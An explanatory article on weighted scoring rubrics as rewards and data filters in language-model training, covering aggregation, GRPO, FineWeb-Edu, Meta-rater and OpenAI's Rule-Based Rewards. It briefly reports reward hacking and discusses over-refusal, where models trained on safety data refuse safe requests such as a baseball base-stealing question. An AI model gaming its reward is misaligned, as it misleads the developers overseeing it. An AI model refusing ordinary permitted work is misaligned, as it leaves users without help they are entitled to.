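# Weighted scoring rubrics as rewards and data filters in AI training

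## What a scoring rubric is and how it enters training

A scoring rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a text or an answer. Teachers have marked essays this way for decades, and AI developers now use rubrics to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. A second language model, called the judge, gives a verdict on each criterion, usually met or not met. An aggregation rule then combines the verdicts into one score. Developers use this score either to choose which texts a model learns from or as a reward that the model is trained to increase.

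### How a language model learns, and where a score comes in

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a program has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually followed a little more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because web pages often do. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it in the same way on a much smaller set of example conversations with good answers.

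In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model has no example to copy. It writes its own answers, a procedure scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This score, called the reward, has to reflect whatever the developer wants from the model.

A rubric can supply scores at each of these stages. Before pretraining or fine-tuning, it can act as a filter: the judge scores candidate texts, and the developer keeps those that score at or above a cutoff. A filter can also select questions on which the model still falls short. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, had their starting model answer each training question eight times and kept only questions on which at least one answer got no credit for an essential criterion. That cut one collection of image questions from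 38,870 to 9,551. A rubric can also be used to choose among several answers from the model, with the best-scoring one going to the user or becoming a new fine-tuning example. Finally, the rubric score can be the reward itself.

The last use, reinforcement learning, demands the most from the judge. A filter works on texts that already exist, so a mistaken verdict only lets in a bad text or throws out a good one. In reinforcement learning, the model changes in response to the verdicts. As Yu and colleagues point out, any systematic error in applying the rubric therefore becomes an incentive.

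### Why use a rubric at all

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits rewards of this kind with much of the progress in reasoning models. A short story or advice to a worried patient can't be scored this way because there is no answer key.

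The older remedy was to collect human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which one they would pick, and its prediction becomes the reward. This works for almost any task, but it typically takes tens of thousands of comparisons, and no one can tell by reading them what they reward as a whole. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Rubrics as Rewards* that preference models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

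A rubric puts the standard for a good answer in writing. Gunjal and colleagues place it between the answer key and the preference model, and they show that an answer key is the smallest possible rubric, with one criterion of weight 1 and a mechanical check instead of a judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives two reasons why rubrics are appealing, and both seem right. People can read why an answer scored as it did, and developers can control which qualities earn reward. Rubrics are also practical because a company that changes its safety policy can edit the list of criteria instead of collecting preference comparisons again.

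The judge can still be unreliable. Wolfe lists several known biases of language models as judges, including a preference for longer answers and their own writing, and difficulty assessing answers to questions they could not solve themselves. Narrow criteria reduce these biases but don't remove them. Reward hacking (raising the reward without achieving what the developer meant it to measure) also remains possible.

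### From verdicts to a score

The commonest aggregation is a normalised weighted sum:

score = (sum of weight × verdict) ÷ (sum of weights)

Each verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing the weighted sum of the verdicts by the total weight gives a score from 0 to 1, so scores are comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty.

In an invented example, a user asks whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is still safe to eat. The rubric has three criteria.

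| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to throw the rice away | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains that reheating does not destroy the toxin bacteria may have left | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to store rice next time | 2 | met | met |
| Score | | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |

With a cutoff of 0.7, answer A narrowly passes and answer B fails. If the score is used as a reward, there may be no cutoff. Answer B then receives 0.5, which is partial credit for an informative reply that never tells the user what to do with the rice.

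A rubric can also subtract points for faults. Suppose the developer adds a criterion with weight −4 for any answer that suggests tasting the rice to check it. The formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives as standard includes negative weights in the numerator but not the denominator, then raises any score below 0 to 0 and lowers any score above 1 to 1. Answer A with the tasting advice would drop to (7 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.3. An answer with only the storage tip and the tasting advice would come to (2 − 4) ÷ 10 = −0.2, which becomes 0.

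Gunjal and colleagues instead reword faults as positive criteria, such as "does not suggest tasting the rice", with a weight of +4. This raises the divisor to 14, and an answer earns the 4 points even if it never mentions tasting. A blank answer therefore scores 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29. Answer B's score rises from 0.5 to 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64, so a cutoff of 0.6 would reject it under the first method and accept it under the second.

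Some developers give the judge the whole list of criteria and have it return a single rating, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. They don't have to choose numerical weights this way. But according to the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), researchers can no longer inspect the separate verdicts or adjust a weight directly.

### GRPO

Most reinforcement learning experiments with rubrics use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in the original work and often 8 or 16 in work with rubrics. Each answer gets a reward, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. Four answers with rewards 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, so their advantages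 are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less so. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the training signal fades. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect of dividing by the spread. When nearly all answers to a question succeed, or nearly all fail, the spread is small, so the rare exceptions get large advantages.

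Only score differences within a group matter in GRPO, so shifting or stretching all the scores for one question by the same amount has no effect. The two ways of handling faults above differ only by such a shift and stretch, so they lead to the same training under GRPO unless a score has been clipped to 0 or 1. They lead to different training with a fixed-cutoff filter.

### Compensatory and conjunctive scoring

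Answer A failed a criterion but still passed because it did well enough on the others. Specialists in educational testing call this compensatory scoring. The alternative is conjunctive scoring, in which an answer must pass every criterion, so both rice answers would fail. ETS's *Cut Scores Primer*, a guide from the American testing organisation, lists this long-standing choice among the decisions to make when setting a pass mark.

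In the rice example, a cutoff of 0.7 offers some protection even under the weighted sum, because the first criterion carries half the total weight and no answer can pass without it. That protection disappears as minor criteria are added. With twenty more of weight 1 each, an answer that meets everything except the instruction to throw the rice away scores 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measure this weakness as the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. They also found that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more credit for less essential requirements than for more essential ones. Five expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 decided which requirements were essential, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

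Another problem with using the weighted sum as a reward is that each criterion adds a fixed amount however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care, which may earn no more than a reminder to drink water. The reminder is very easy for the model to include, so training that maximises the expected reward does not favour the decision. The paper proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. The gain from improving on one criterion then depends on the others in its group. If two other criteria are each met half the time, independently, an improvement on the third is worth only a quarter of what it would be if both were always met. Credit still adds up across groups, so this is a compromise between a weighted sum and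 full conjunctive scoring.

The paper tested the change on medical questions with a small model, Qwen3-4B. On physician-written criteria not used in training, the model scored 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training on the plain sum, and 36.8 after training on the grouped version, which also adds to each group a description of what counts as failure. Changing the aggregation helped, but training still lowered the score on this measure.

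Rewarding only answers that meet every criterion can leave a model with nothing to learn from. Suppose a model meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently. About 11% of its answers meet all ten, and in a GRPO group of eight answers there is a 40% chance that none does. Every answer in that group then gets zero, so the model learns nothing even from one that met nine criteria. Judge errors compound in the same way. If the judge wrongly fails a criterion one time in twenty, a flawless answer has only a 60% chance of passing all ten.

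Many developers therefore keep the sum and add a veto, a rule by which failing one criterion cancels or caps the score. Yu and colleagues divide their criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, only partly meets two or more of them, falls into a repetition loop, or mixes languages. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses a milder veto. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion brings a penalty score for one dimension of the rubric but does not affect the others. A veto relies heavily on a single verdict, which is easier to justify for a repetition loop than for a criterion such as "shows empathy", on which competent people disagree.

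### Where the idea came from

Rubrics were originally meant to address disagreement among markers. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had many judges grade the same student papers, and traced more than half of the variability in the grades to random error or readers' personal preferences. By 1974 Diederich had turned this work into a rating slip with eight criteria, each on a five-point scale. Ideas and organization counted double, which gave them 40% of the total weight, while wording, flavor, usage, punctuation, spelling and handwriting counted once. Suskie (2023), who writes on educational assessment, regards the slip as the pioneer of what teachers now call an analytic rubric, which scores each criterion separately. With a holistic rubric, the marker makes one overall judgement, which is quicker but more open to the halo effect, where a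 good impression on one point influences the judgement of all the others.

Two systems from 2022 applied a similar approach to chatbots. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's Sparrow, which had 23 written rules. Human raters judged conversations against one rule at a time. DeepMind used the resulting scores to filter conversations for fine-tuning, to choose the best of eight candidate answers, and as part of the reward. The reward added the mean of the rule scores to a score for general human preference, so every rule counted equally.

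In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic almost entirely removed human raters from judging harm. They wrote roughly ten principles, and a model criticised and revised its own answers in light of them. The revised answers became fine-tuning data. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the better one according to a principle. Those choices, together with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a preference model whose score served as the reward. The principles had no weights, and the preference model's single score did not show how much each principle had counted.

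## FineWeb-Edu: filtering web text with a five-point rubric

Sparrow and Constitutional AI applied written rules to a chatbot's answers. In 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts and publishes open AI models and datasets, used a rubric at a much earlier stage, to select web pages for pretraining. The pages came from FineWeb, its collection of 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built FineWeb and the selected subset, FineWeb-Edu.

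FineWeb was already fairly clean because simple rules had removed adult sites, near-duplicates and pages on which very few lines end in punctuation. Such rules filter out broken pages, but they can't separate a good explanation of photosynthesis from a sales brochure for plant lamps. Meta and Microsoft had trained classifiers to find educational pages for their Llama 3 and Phi-3 models but did not publish the data.

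### The five points

The rubric measures how useful a page would be for teaching at primary and grade-school level. A page starts at zero and can earn up to five points.

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even alongside advertising |
| 2 | Some material relevant to education, though possibly superficial, disorganised or mixed with other content |
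| 3 | A coherent introduction to key ideas from school curricula, even if incomplete or partly too hard for grade school |
| 4 | Clear and substantial teaching material at grade-school level, like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant content |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material for these ages, thorough and easy to follow, with nothing off the subject |

The judge writes a justification of at most 100 words, then gives its total score. Penedo and colleagues tried several prompt formats and found that adding up points worked best. They think that adding points, unlike choosing a single rating from fixed categories, lets the judge build its score one criterion at a time.

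The five criteria each have a weight of 1, but they work more like successive levels. The second point goes to material that "does not align closely with educational standards", which can hardly be true of a page that also earns the third. Since the judge also reports only the total, the rubric works much like a holistic one with five described levels. The cutoff was the only number the developers could still adjust after the judge had scored the pages.

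The team chose the school level so that the judge would not favour highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. A good page on quantum mechanics for graduate students can still earn three points, because the third criterion allows ideas that are too hard for grade school. The fourth criterion does not allow them, but a page needs only three points to be included.

### A cheap copy of the judge

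Hugging Face used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, as the judge to score 460,000 pages drawn at random from one snapshot. Using it to score all 15 trillion tokens would have been far more expensive, so the team trained a small classifier to predict its scores.

The classifier uses an existing embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, then a linear regression to predict Llama's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights apply to the embedding's numbers, which have no simple relation to the five criteria. The team fitted the regression to 410,000 of the scored pages and held back the other 50,000 to check it. The program rounds each prediction to a whole number from 0 to 5, so a page with a predicted score of 2.6 passes a cutoff of 3. Running the classifier on all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours.

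At the cutoff of 3, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the held-back pages. F1 combines two proportions: the share of pages passing the classifier that Llama had also scored at 3 or more, and the share of Llama's passing pages that the classifier finds. If both were 82%, Llama would have rejected nearly one in five of the pages the classifier let through. Accuracy would probably be higher, because it also counts the easy rejections, but it would be less informative about the pages that end up in the dataset. Both figures measure how well the classifier matches Llama's scores, which may themselves be wrong.

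### Choosing the cutoff

To choose the cutoff, the team filtered FineWeb at several levels, trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each version, and compared their average accuracy on a set of benchmarks. A cutoff of 3 gave the best average. It was a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the filter helps most, and performance on others such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

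Raising the rubric cutoff by one point removes most of the text. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two versions Hugging Face released contain 5.4 trillion tokens at a cutoff of 2 and 1.3 trillion at a cutoff of 3. These are 36% and about 9% of FineWeb.

Hugging Face then trained a model of the same size on 350 billion tokens. Compared with ordinary FineWeb, the filtered text raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, from 33% to 37%. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, while one trained on the next best open dataset needed about 300 billion. These results are from 2024 and a very small model, and the scores are now of historical interest, but other teams have built on the method. IBM's GneissWeb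 team had a different model score 600,000 pages with a similar prompt, and two later projects described below also started from similar scales.

The cutoff experiment has two weaknesses. First, some of the benchmarks resemble the rubric, so pages chosen for their use in grade school are likely to help with grade-school science questions. Second, a run of 28 billion tokens uses about 2% of the 1.3 trillion that pass a cutoff of 3, so no page has to appear twice, and the experiment can't show any harm from discarding pages. A developer who wants to train on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, would have to go through the filtered set more than eleven times.

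Emami Gohari and colleagues object to filters that remove around 90% of the text for this reason. They combined several milder filters and kept about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 2.73 points higher on average when trained on this text than when trained on FineWeb. The team also set separate readability cutoffs for each category, after finding that a single cutoff penalizes subjects such as science and medicine, where good pages are harder to read than the average page.

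### Whose idea of "educational"

The filter changed the mix of topics in the dataset. Penedo and colleagues grouped samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu by topic and found that FineWeb-Edu had a larger share of education, teaching, history, culture and politics, and a smaller share of business, finance, law, entertainment, film, travel and real estate.

The team also measured perplexity on many kinds of writing. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The team did not remove overlaps between the training data and these test texts, because it wanted to see how well each dataset covered each kind of writing.

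| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets labelled as white English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets labelled as African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The model trained on text for schoolchildren got better at predicting research papers, so the grade-school wording did not keep academic writing out. It got much worse at predicting informal writing. Perplexity nearly doubled on tweets by white users and more than doubled on tweets in African American English, which the first model already predicted less well. A filter for teaching material will remove most chatter, which is reasonable for an educational dataset. It becomes a problem when developers treat the score as a general measure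 of quality and use it to select all of a model's web text.

The label depends on Hugging Face's definition of educational value, which was usefulness to schoolchildren, and on Llama's scores for how well pages met it. A regression model then extended an approximation of those scores to the rest of the web. No teacher marked any of the 460,000 pages Llama scored. If several teachers had, they would probably have disagreed about how superficial an overview can be and still earn a point, much as the markers in Diederich's 1961 study disagreed with one another. With only one judge, there is no disagreement to measure, so the label looks more objective than it is. Hugging Face did publish the full prompt, so anyone who dislikes its definition can read it and write another.

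### Small trials and larger models

Choosing a filter with small models assumes that it will affect larger ones in the same way. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Magic Correlations* with models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on mixtures of web text, code and reference works, and compared mixtures containing FineWeb-Edu with those containing RefinedWeb, an older, much more lightly filtered collection.

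On natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5.0 points in the smaller model and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger one. The reversal was weaker after fine-tuning but still present. On science questions, FineWeb-Edu helped at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

The reversal is a good reason for caution, but the filter may not be the only cause. RefinedWeb differs from FineWeb-Edu in more than the educational filter, and the mixtures built on it also used a different source of code. Two of the four inference tests have only 277 and 56 questions, so part of the swing may be due to chance. The gain in science is easier to believe because it appears at both sizes and agrees with Hugging Face's own results.

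### Quality tiers

A cutoff treats a page that barely passes the same as the best page in the collection. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more gradual scheme. Reflection pretrained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. The company trained its own quality classifier on a language-model judge's judgments, ranked its English web text by the classifier's score, and divided the text into twenty tiers of equal size. It dropped the bottom eleven tiers. Pages near the top appear about twice in training and those further down appear less often; the average is about 1.5 times.

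There is therefore still a hard cutoff, with 45% of the text above it, but a page just above the cutoff now counts for less than an excellent one. Reflection compared this tapered schedule with one that repeats all nine tiers equally. It measured compute efficiency, which is the computation the baseline would need to reach the same prediction error, divided by the computation actually used. The tapered schedule was roughly 10% more efficient. Reflection regards differences below 5% as noise, so the gain is probably real, though modest.

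The trials on how many tiers to keep are more relevant to choosing a cutoff. Keeping only the top three tiers worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping the top six worked best at the largest scales tested. The full training run was much longer still, so Reflection kept nine. Reflection could detect this shift because it shrank the supply of text along with the length of the run in each trial, so pages repeated about as often as they would in the final training. Hugging Face's cutoff experiment had no such control, so a cutoff of 3 may well have been right for 28 billion tokens but too strict for several trillion.

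Reflection also tested the FineWeb-Edu classifier against its own. On a small set of pages that its staff had picked by hand as clearly good or bad, it measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a good page above a bad one. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.52, barely better than chance, and Reflection's scored 0.91. This test makes FineWeb-Edu's classifier look worse than it is, because Reflection chose the pages to expose particular failures, for example on well-written documents about taboo subjects, and a page can be well written without being useful in a primary school. On a natural sample of web pages, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.66 and Reflection's 0.95, but the correct answers came from the judge that Reflection's classifier had learned to imitate. Reflection also ran training experiments, which are better evidence, and they ranked the classifiers in the same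 order. The results mainly show that a score for educational value is a poor substitute for a score for general quality.

### Learning the weights

When a filter combines scores for different qualities, each score needs a weight. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used training results to set the weights. They gave every document in a 627-billion-token collection 25 scores. Some were simple statistics, such as word count or the share of capital letters. Others measured similarity to books, Wikipedia or mathematical text, and eleven came from classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's.

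The team made four of those classifiers itself, for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. It used much the same method as Hugging Face, with a Llama judge scoring text on an additive five-point rubric and a small model trained to imitate the judge. The professionalism rubric rewards almost the opposite kind of text from FineWeb-Edu's, giving a nursery rhyme one point and reserving the fifth for texts such as patents and advanced academic papers.

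The method then finds the weights in five steps:

1. Draw a random set of 25 weights and use the weighted sum to rank all the documents.
2. Train a tiny model, with 18 million parameters, on the top-ranked documents and measure its prediction error on a separate validation set.
3. Repeat this with new random weights, 256 times in all.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the error from the weights.
5. Try a very large number of further weightings in the regression, which needs no more training, and average the ones with the lowest predicted error.

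Zhuang and colleagues tested the result by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from each method of selection.

| Method of selection | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 43.78 |
| All 25 scores, equal weights | 44.65 |
| FineWeb-Edu score alone | 45.76 |
| Writing-style score alone | 45.83 |
| Best single score (another educational-value classifier) | 46.16 |
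| All 25 scores, learned weights | 47.01 |

Adding up 25 scores with equal weights did worse than using FineWeb-Edu's score alone, so more criteria don't help if the weights are wrong. Selecting only documents that did well on all four of the new scores also did poorly, giving 45.17 against 46.35 for a learned weighting of the same four. With all 25 scores, such a rule left too little text to train on.

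However, most of the learned weights are surprisingly close to equal. Equal weighting would give each score 4%, and 22 of the 25 learned weights lie between 3.7% and 5.6%. The other three, for cleanliness, average word length and writing style, are close to zero. A gain of 2.4 points from so small a change is hard to explain unless most of it came from giving those three scores almost no weight.

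Writing style has the lowest weight of all, at 0.05%, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude that it has minimal impact. Yet selecting by writing style alone produced data about as good as selecting by FineWeb-Edu's score. Perhaps the other scores already capture most of what the style score measures. A learned weight shows what a score adds to the others, so a low weight doesn't mean that the quality itself matters little.

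The 256 trial models together used less than 1% of the computation needed to train one 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scoring the documents took about 1.4 times as much computation as that training, although the scores can be reused. The method also depends on tiny models being a good guide to large ones, and the reversal that Fan and colleagues found casts some doubt on that. But weights from trial models of 46 million parameters selected 94.6% of the same data, and a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text still scored 3.1 points higher than one trained on randomly chosen text. The procedure still relies on human judgement, but much of it now goes into choosing the validation text rather than the weights.

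### Pages that repeat each other

All these methods score each document by itself. A cutoff of 3 would admit a thousand similar explanations of photosynthesis if each scored 3, although a model learns little from the last nine hundred. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, studied this problem in October using synthetic text that a language model had produced by rewriting web pages. They continued training a 400-million-parameter model on data chosen by several methods. Some methods scored documents one at a time, and others took into account the documents already selected.

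Picking the documents with the highest FineWeb-Edu scores was no better than picking at random. With one rewriting of each source page, the average over eight benchmarks was 30.3% for the highest-scoring documents and 30.4% for random ones. With ten rewritings, the averages were 28.7% and 29.6%. The best method with one rewriting reached 31.9% by adding documents one by one and marking down any candidate that would push the model's parameters in the same direction as those already chosen. With fifty rewritings, even the methods that compare documents fell slightly below random choice at their standard settings.

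This is relevant to choosing a cutoff, but so far only for synthetic text, where many documents share a source and a style. Ordinary web pages vary more, and Hugging Face had removed near-duplicates within each snapshot before scoring the pages. But raising the cutoff is unlikely to help a developer who filters rewritten text if the pages above it mostly repeat the same content.

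## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards: fitting weights to ranked examples

Meta-rater needed 256 small training runs to find its weights. OpenAI used much less compute to find the weights for a rubric that served as a reward. It took answers whose correct order it already knew and fitted the weights so that the scores reproduced that order.

OpenAI used rule-based rewards to teach a chatbot which requests to refuse and how to refuse them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early version, in which GPT-4 classified answers using a rubric, and the classifications determined an extra reward for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full method. OpenAI had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

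Human preferences had worked badly for this purpose. Annotators followed their own habits where the instructions were vague. In one experiment, some favoured answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

### From a policy to propositions

OpenAI's behaviour policy assigns each request one of three response types. Requests for criminal advice get a hard refusal, in which the model briefly apologises and says it can't help. Users who talk about harming themselves get a soft refusal, in which the model acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods. The model should comply with everything else, including requests that only sound dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

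The team split this policy into 21 true-or-false statements about an answer, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A proposition can count differently depending on the response type. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is necessary in a soft refusal but a fault in a hard one.

The judge model evaluates one proposition at a time. Its prompt contains a description of the policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to answer yes or no. The program then calculates a score from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", so the score might be 0.93 instead of 1.

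Rules then define which combinations of propositions are good. In a simplified version for hard refusals, a plain refusal with an apology is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and any answer that complies is unacceptable. The full system has five classes, including separate ones for illogical answers and disallowed content. The program estimates how likely an answer is to belong to each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescales the five results so that they add up to 1.

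The weights apply to the proposition and class probabilities. There are 20 of these features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for complying. Including the class probabilities lets a weighted sum reward a combination of qualities. If an ideal answer needs three qualities and each has a probability of 0.9, their product is 0.73, but it falls to 0.08 if one of the probabilities drops to 0.1.

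### Fitting the weights

The total reward for an answer is

total reward = helpfulness reward + (weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …)

The helpfulness reward comes from a preference model trained on comparisons that ignore safety. Mu and colleagues found that, on requests that call for a hard refusal, this model did not separate perfect refusals from bad ones, or even from answers with disallowed content. The weighted features are therefore needed to rank these responses.

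The team created ranked examples by having a model without safety training write four answers to each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the four might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer that gives the forbidden content. Automatic filters checked that each answer had the intended qualities. Because the team had specified the faults in each answer, it knew the ranking without asking anyone to compare them.

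A program then adjusts the weights to reduce a hinge loss. For every pair in which answer A should rank above answer B, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of B − total reward of A)

The loss is zero once A leads by at least 1. Otherwise it grows with the size of the shortfall.

In an invented example, a user asks for malware. Answer A refuses politely, and the preference model gives it a helpfulness reward of 0.5. Answer B refuses with a lecture on the user's morals and gets 1.2, perhaps because it is longer. The judge estimates the probability of judgmental language at 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The weight on this feature starts at 0, so B, the worse answer, has the higher total reward. Each step changes the weight by the difference between the two feature values, 0.8, in the direction that lowers the loss.

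| Step | Weight on "judgmental" | Total for A | Total for B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 1.06 |
| 2 | −1.6 | 0.34 | −0.24 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −2.4 | 0.26 | −0.96 | 0 |

The second step corrects the order, and the third makes the lead large enough. The real procedure moves all the weights together in much smaller steps and averages the loss over all the pairs. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

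The weight in the example reflects the preference model's error as well as the seriousness of the fault. If the preference model had scored the lecture −0.6, the loss would have been zero and the weight would have stayed at 0. This fits the company's stated aim of enforcing the safety rules without changing the reward more than necessary, so that the preference model can still influence things like writing style. But it also means the weights need refitting whenever the preference model changes.

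Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with two sets chosen by hand. The small set ran from 1 for the ideal class to −1 for disallowed content, and the large set multiplied those weights by ten. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, the medium-sized model reached 94.1 with the fitted weights, 93.1 with the small set and 92.9 with the large set, differences barely larger than the measurement error. The style of hard refusals differed much more. With the fitted weights 77% were ideal, compared with 68% for the large set and 3% for the small set. Fitting therefore seems to have helped mainly by finding how strong the rules had to be relative to the helpfulness reward. About 300 prompts per response type would have been enough to fit the weights.

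### How accurate the judge was

The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the wording of the judge's prompts. They also measured how often judges of four sizes agreed with the labels. The largest was similar in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much computation. For requests the model should comply with, the last column below shows how often the fitted reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one.

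| Judge | Mean accuracy on propositions (%) | Ideal answer outranked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8 | 32.7 |
| Small | 68.1 | 17.3 |
| Medium | 74.8 | 5.4 |
| Large | 93.6 | 1.5 |

The smallest judge was less accurate than a coin toss. It was right about insulting language only 2% of the time, probably because it answered yes to nearly everything and few answers contain insults. The medium judge got a quarter of the propositions wrong, yet the reward built on its verdicts rarely ranked the ideal answer incorrectly. One likely reason is that fitting can make use of a biased judge. If the judge gives judgmental answers a 0.9 probability of being judgmental and polite ones 0.7, it is wrong about every polite answer, but a fitted weight can still use the difference of 0.2 to score the two kinds differently.

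Judge size also affected the trained chatbot. Models trained with larger judges refused fewer safe requests, while their safety stayed about the same.

Mu and colleagues split up the policy because they had observed that language models classify single, specific features more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. To give one overall rating, a judge has to identify which response type applies and what that type requires, then check the answer for each quality and weigh them all. With propositions, it only has to check for one quality at a time, and ordinary code handles the other steps. Mistakes are also easier to fix, because the researchers can see which proposition the judge gets wrong and rewrite that prompt.

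Even the largest judge was less accurate on some propositions than on others. Its lowest accuracy, 82.9%, was on whether an answer complies fully, which the team defined as being complete and accurate. Judging that requires knowledge of the question's subject. Accuracy was also relatively low on whether an answer prescribes solutions (86.2%) and whether it gently encourages the user to seek help (87.9%). The judge scored above 99% on threats, insults and disclaimers, though always answering no would probably also score well on threats, because they are rare.

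A topic that sounds subjective can be easy to judge. The largest judge was 98.3% accurate on whether an apology acknowledges the user's emotional state, but only 90.9% accurate on whether an answer contains a short apology. Acknowledging the user's emotional state is a narrow substitute for empathy that a reader can check against the text. No proposition covers whether the apology would comfort anyone.

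### Results

The team trained three versions of a large model. The first used only helpfulness data. The second added safety comparisons from experienced annotators, who rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third used the rule-based reward, with the ideal synthetic answers as fine-tuning examples. Researchers on the team then assessed answers from all three without knowing which model had produced each one.

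| Training | Answers without disallowed content (%) | Safe requests not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model with human safety data scored lower because it refused too often. For example, it apologised and said it couldn't help when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

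The comparison of 97.1 with 91.7 treats a harmful answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. By that measure, even the model with no safety data beat the one with human safety data. A developer more worried about harm might prefer the model with human safety data. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot users, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 1.2% of that model's answers, compared with 4.8% for the model with rule-based rewards and 14.3% for the model trained only on helpfulness.

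The human data also contained too few bad refusals, a flaw that has little to do with human judgement. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their ranked answers, so the preference model was trained on far more examples of good refusals than of bad ones. The first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the test set. The team replaced some of the other answers with refusals and trained again, and the table shows the results after this fix. A better-balanced dataset might have narrowed the gap further, but a rule-based reward makes this kind of error less likely because it penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the model produces one during training.

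### Where the rules run out

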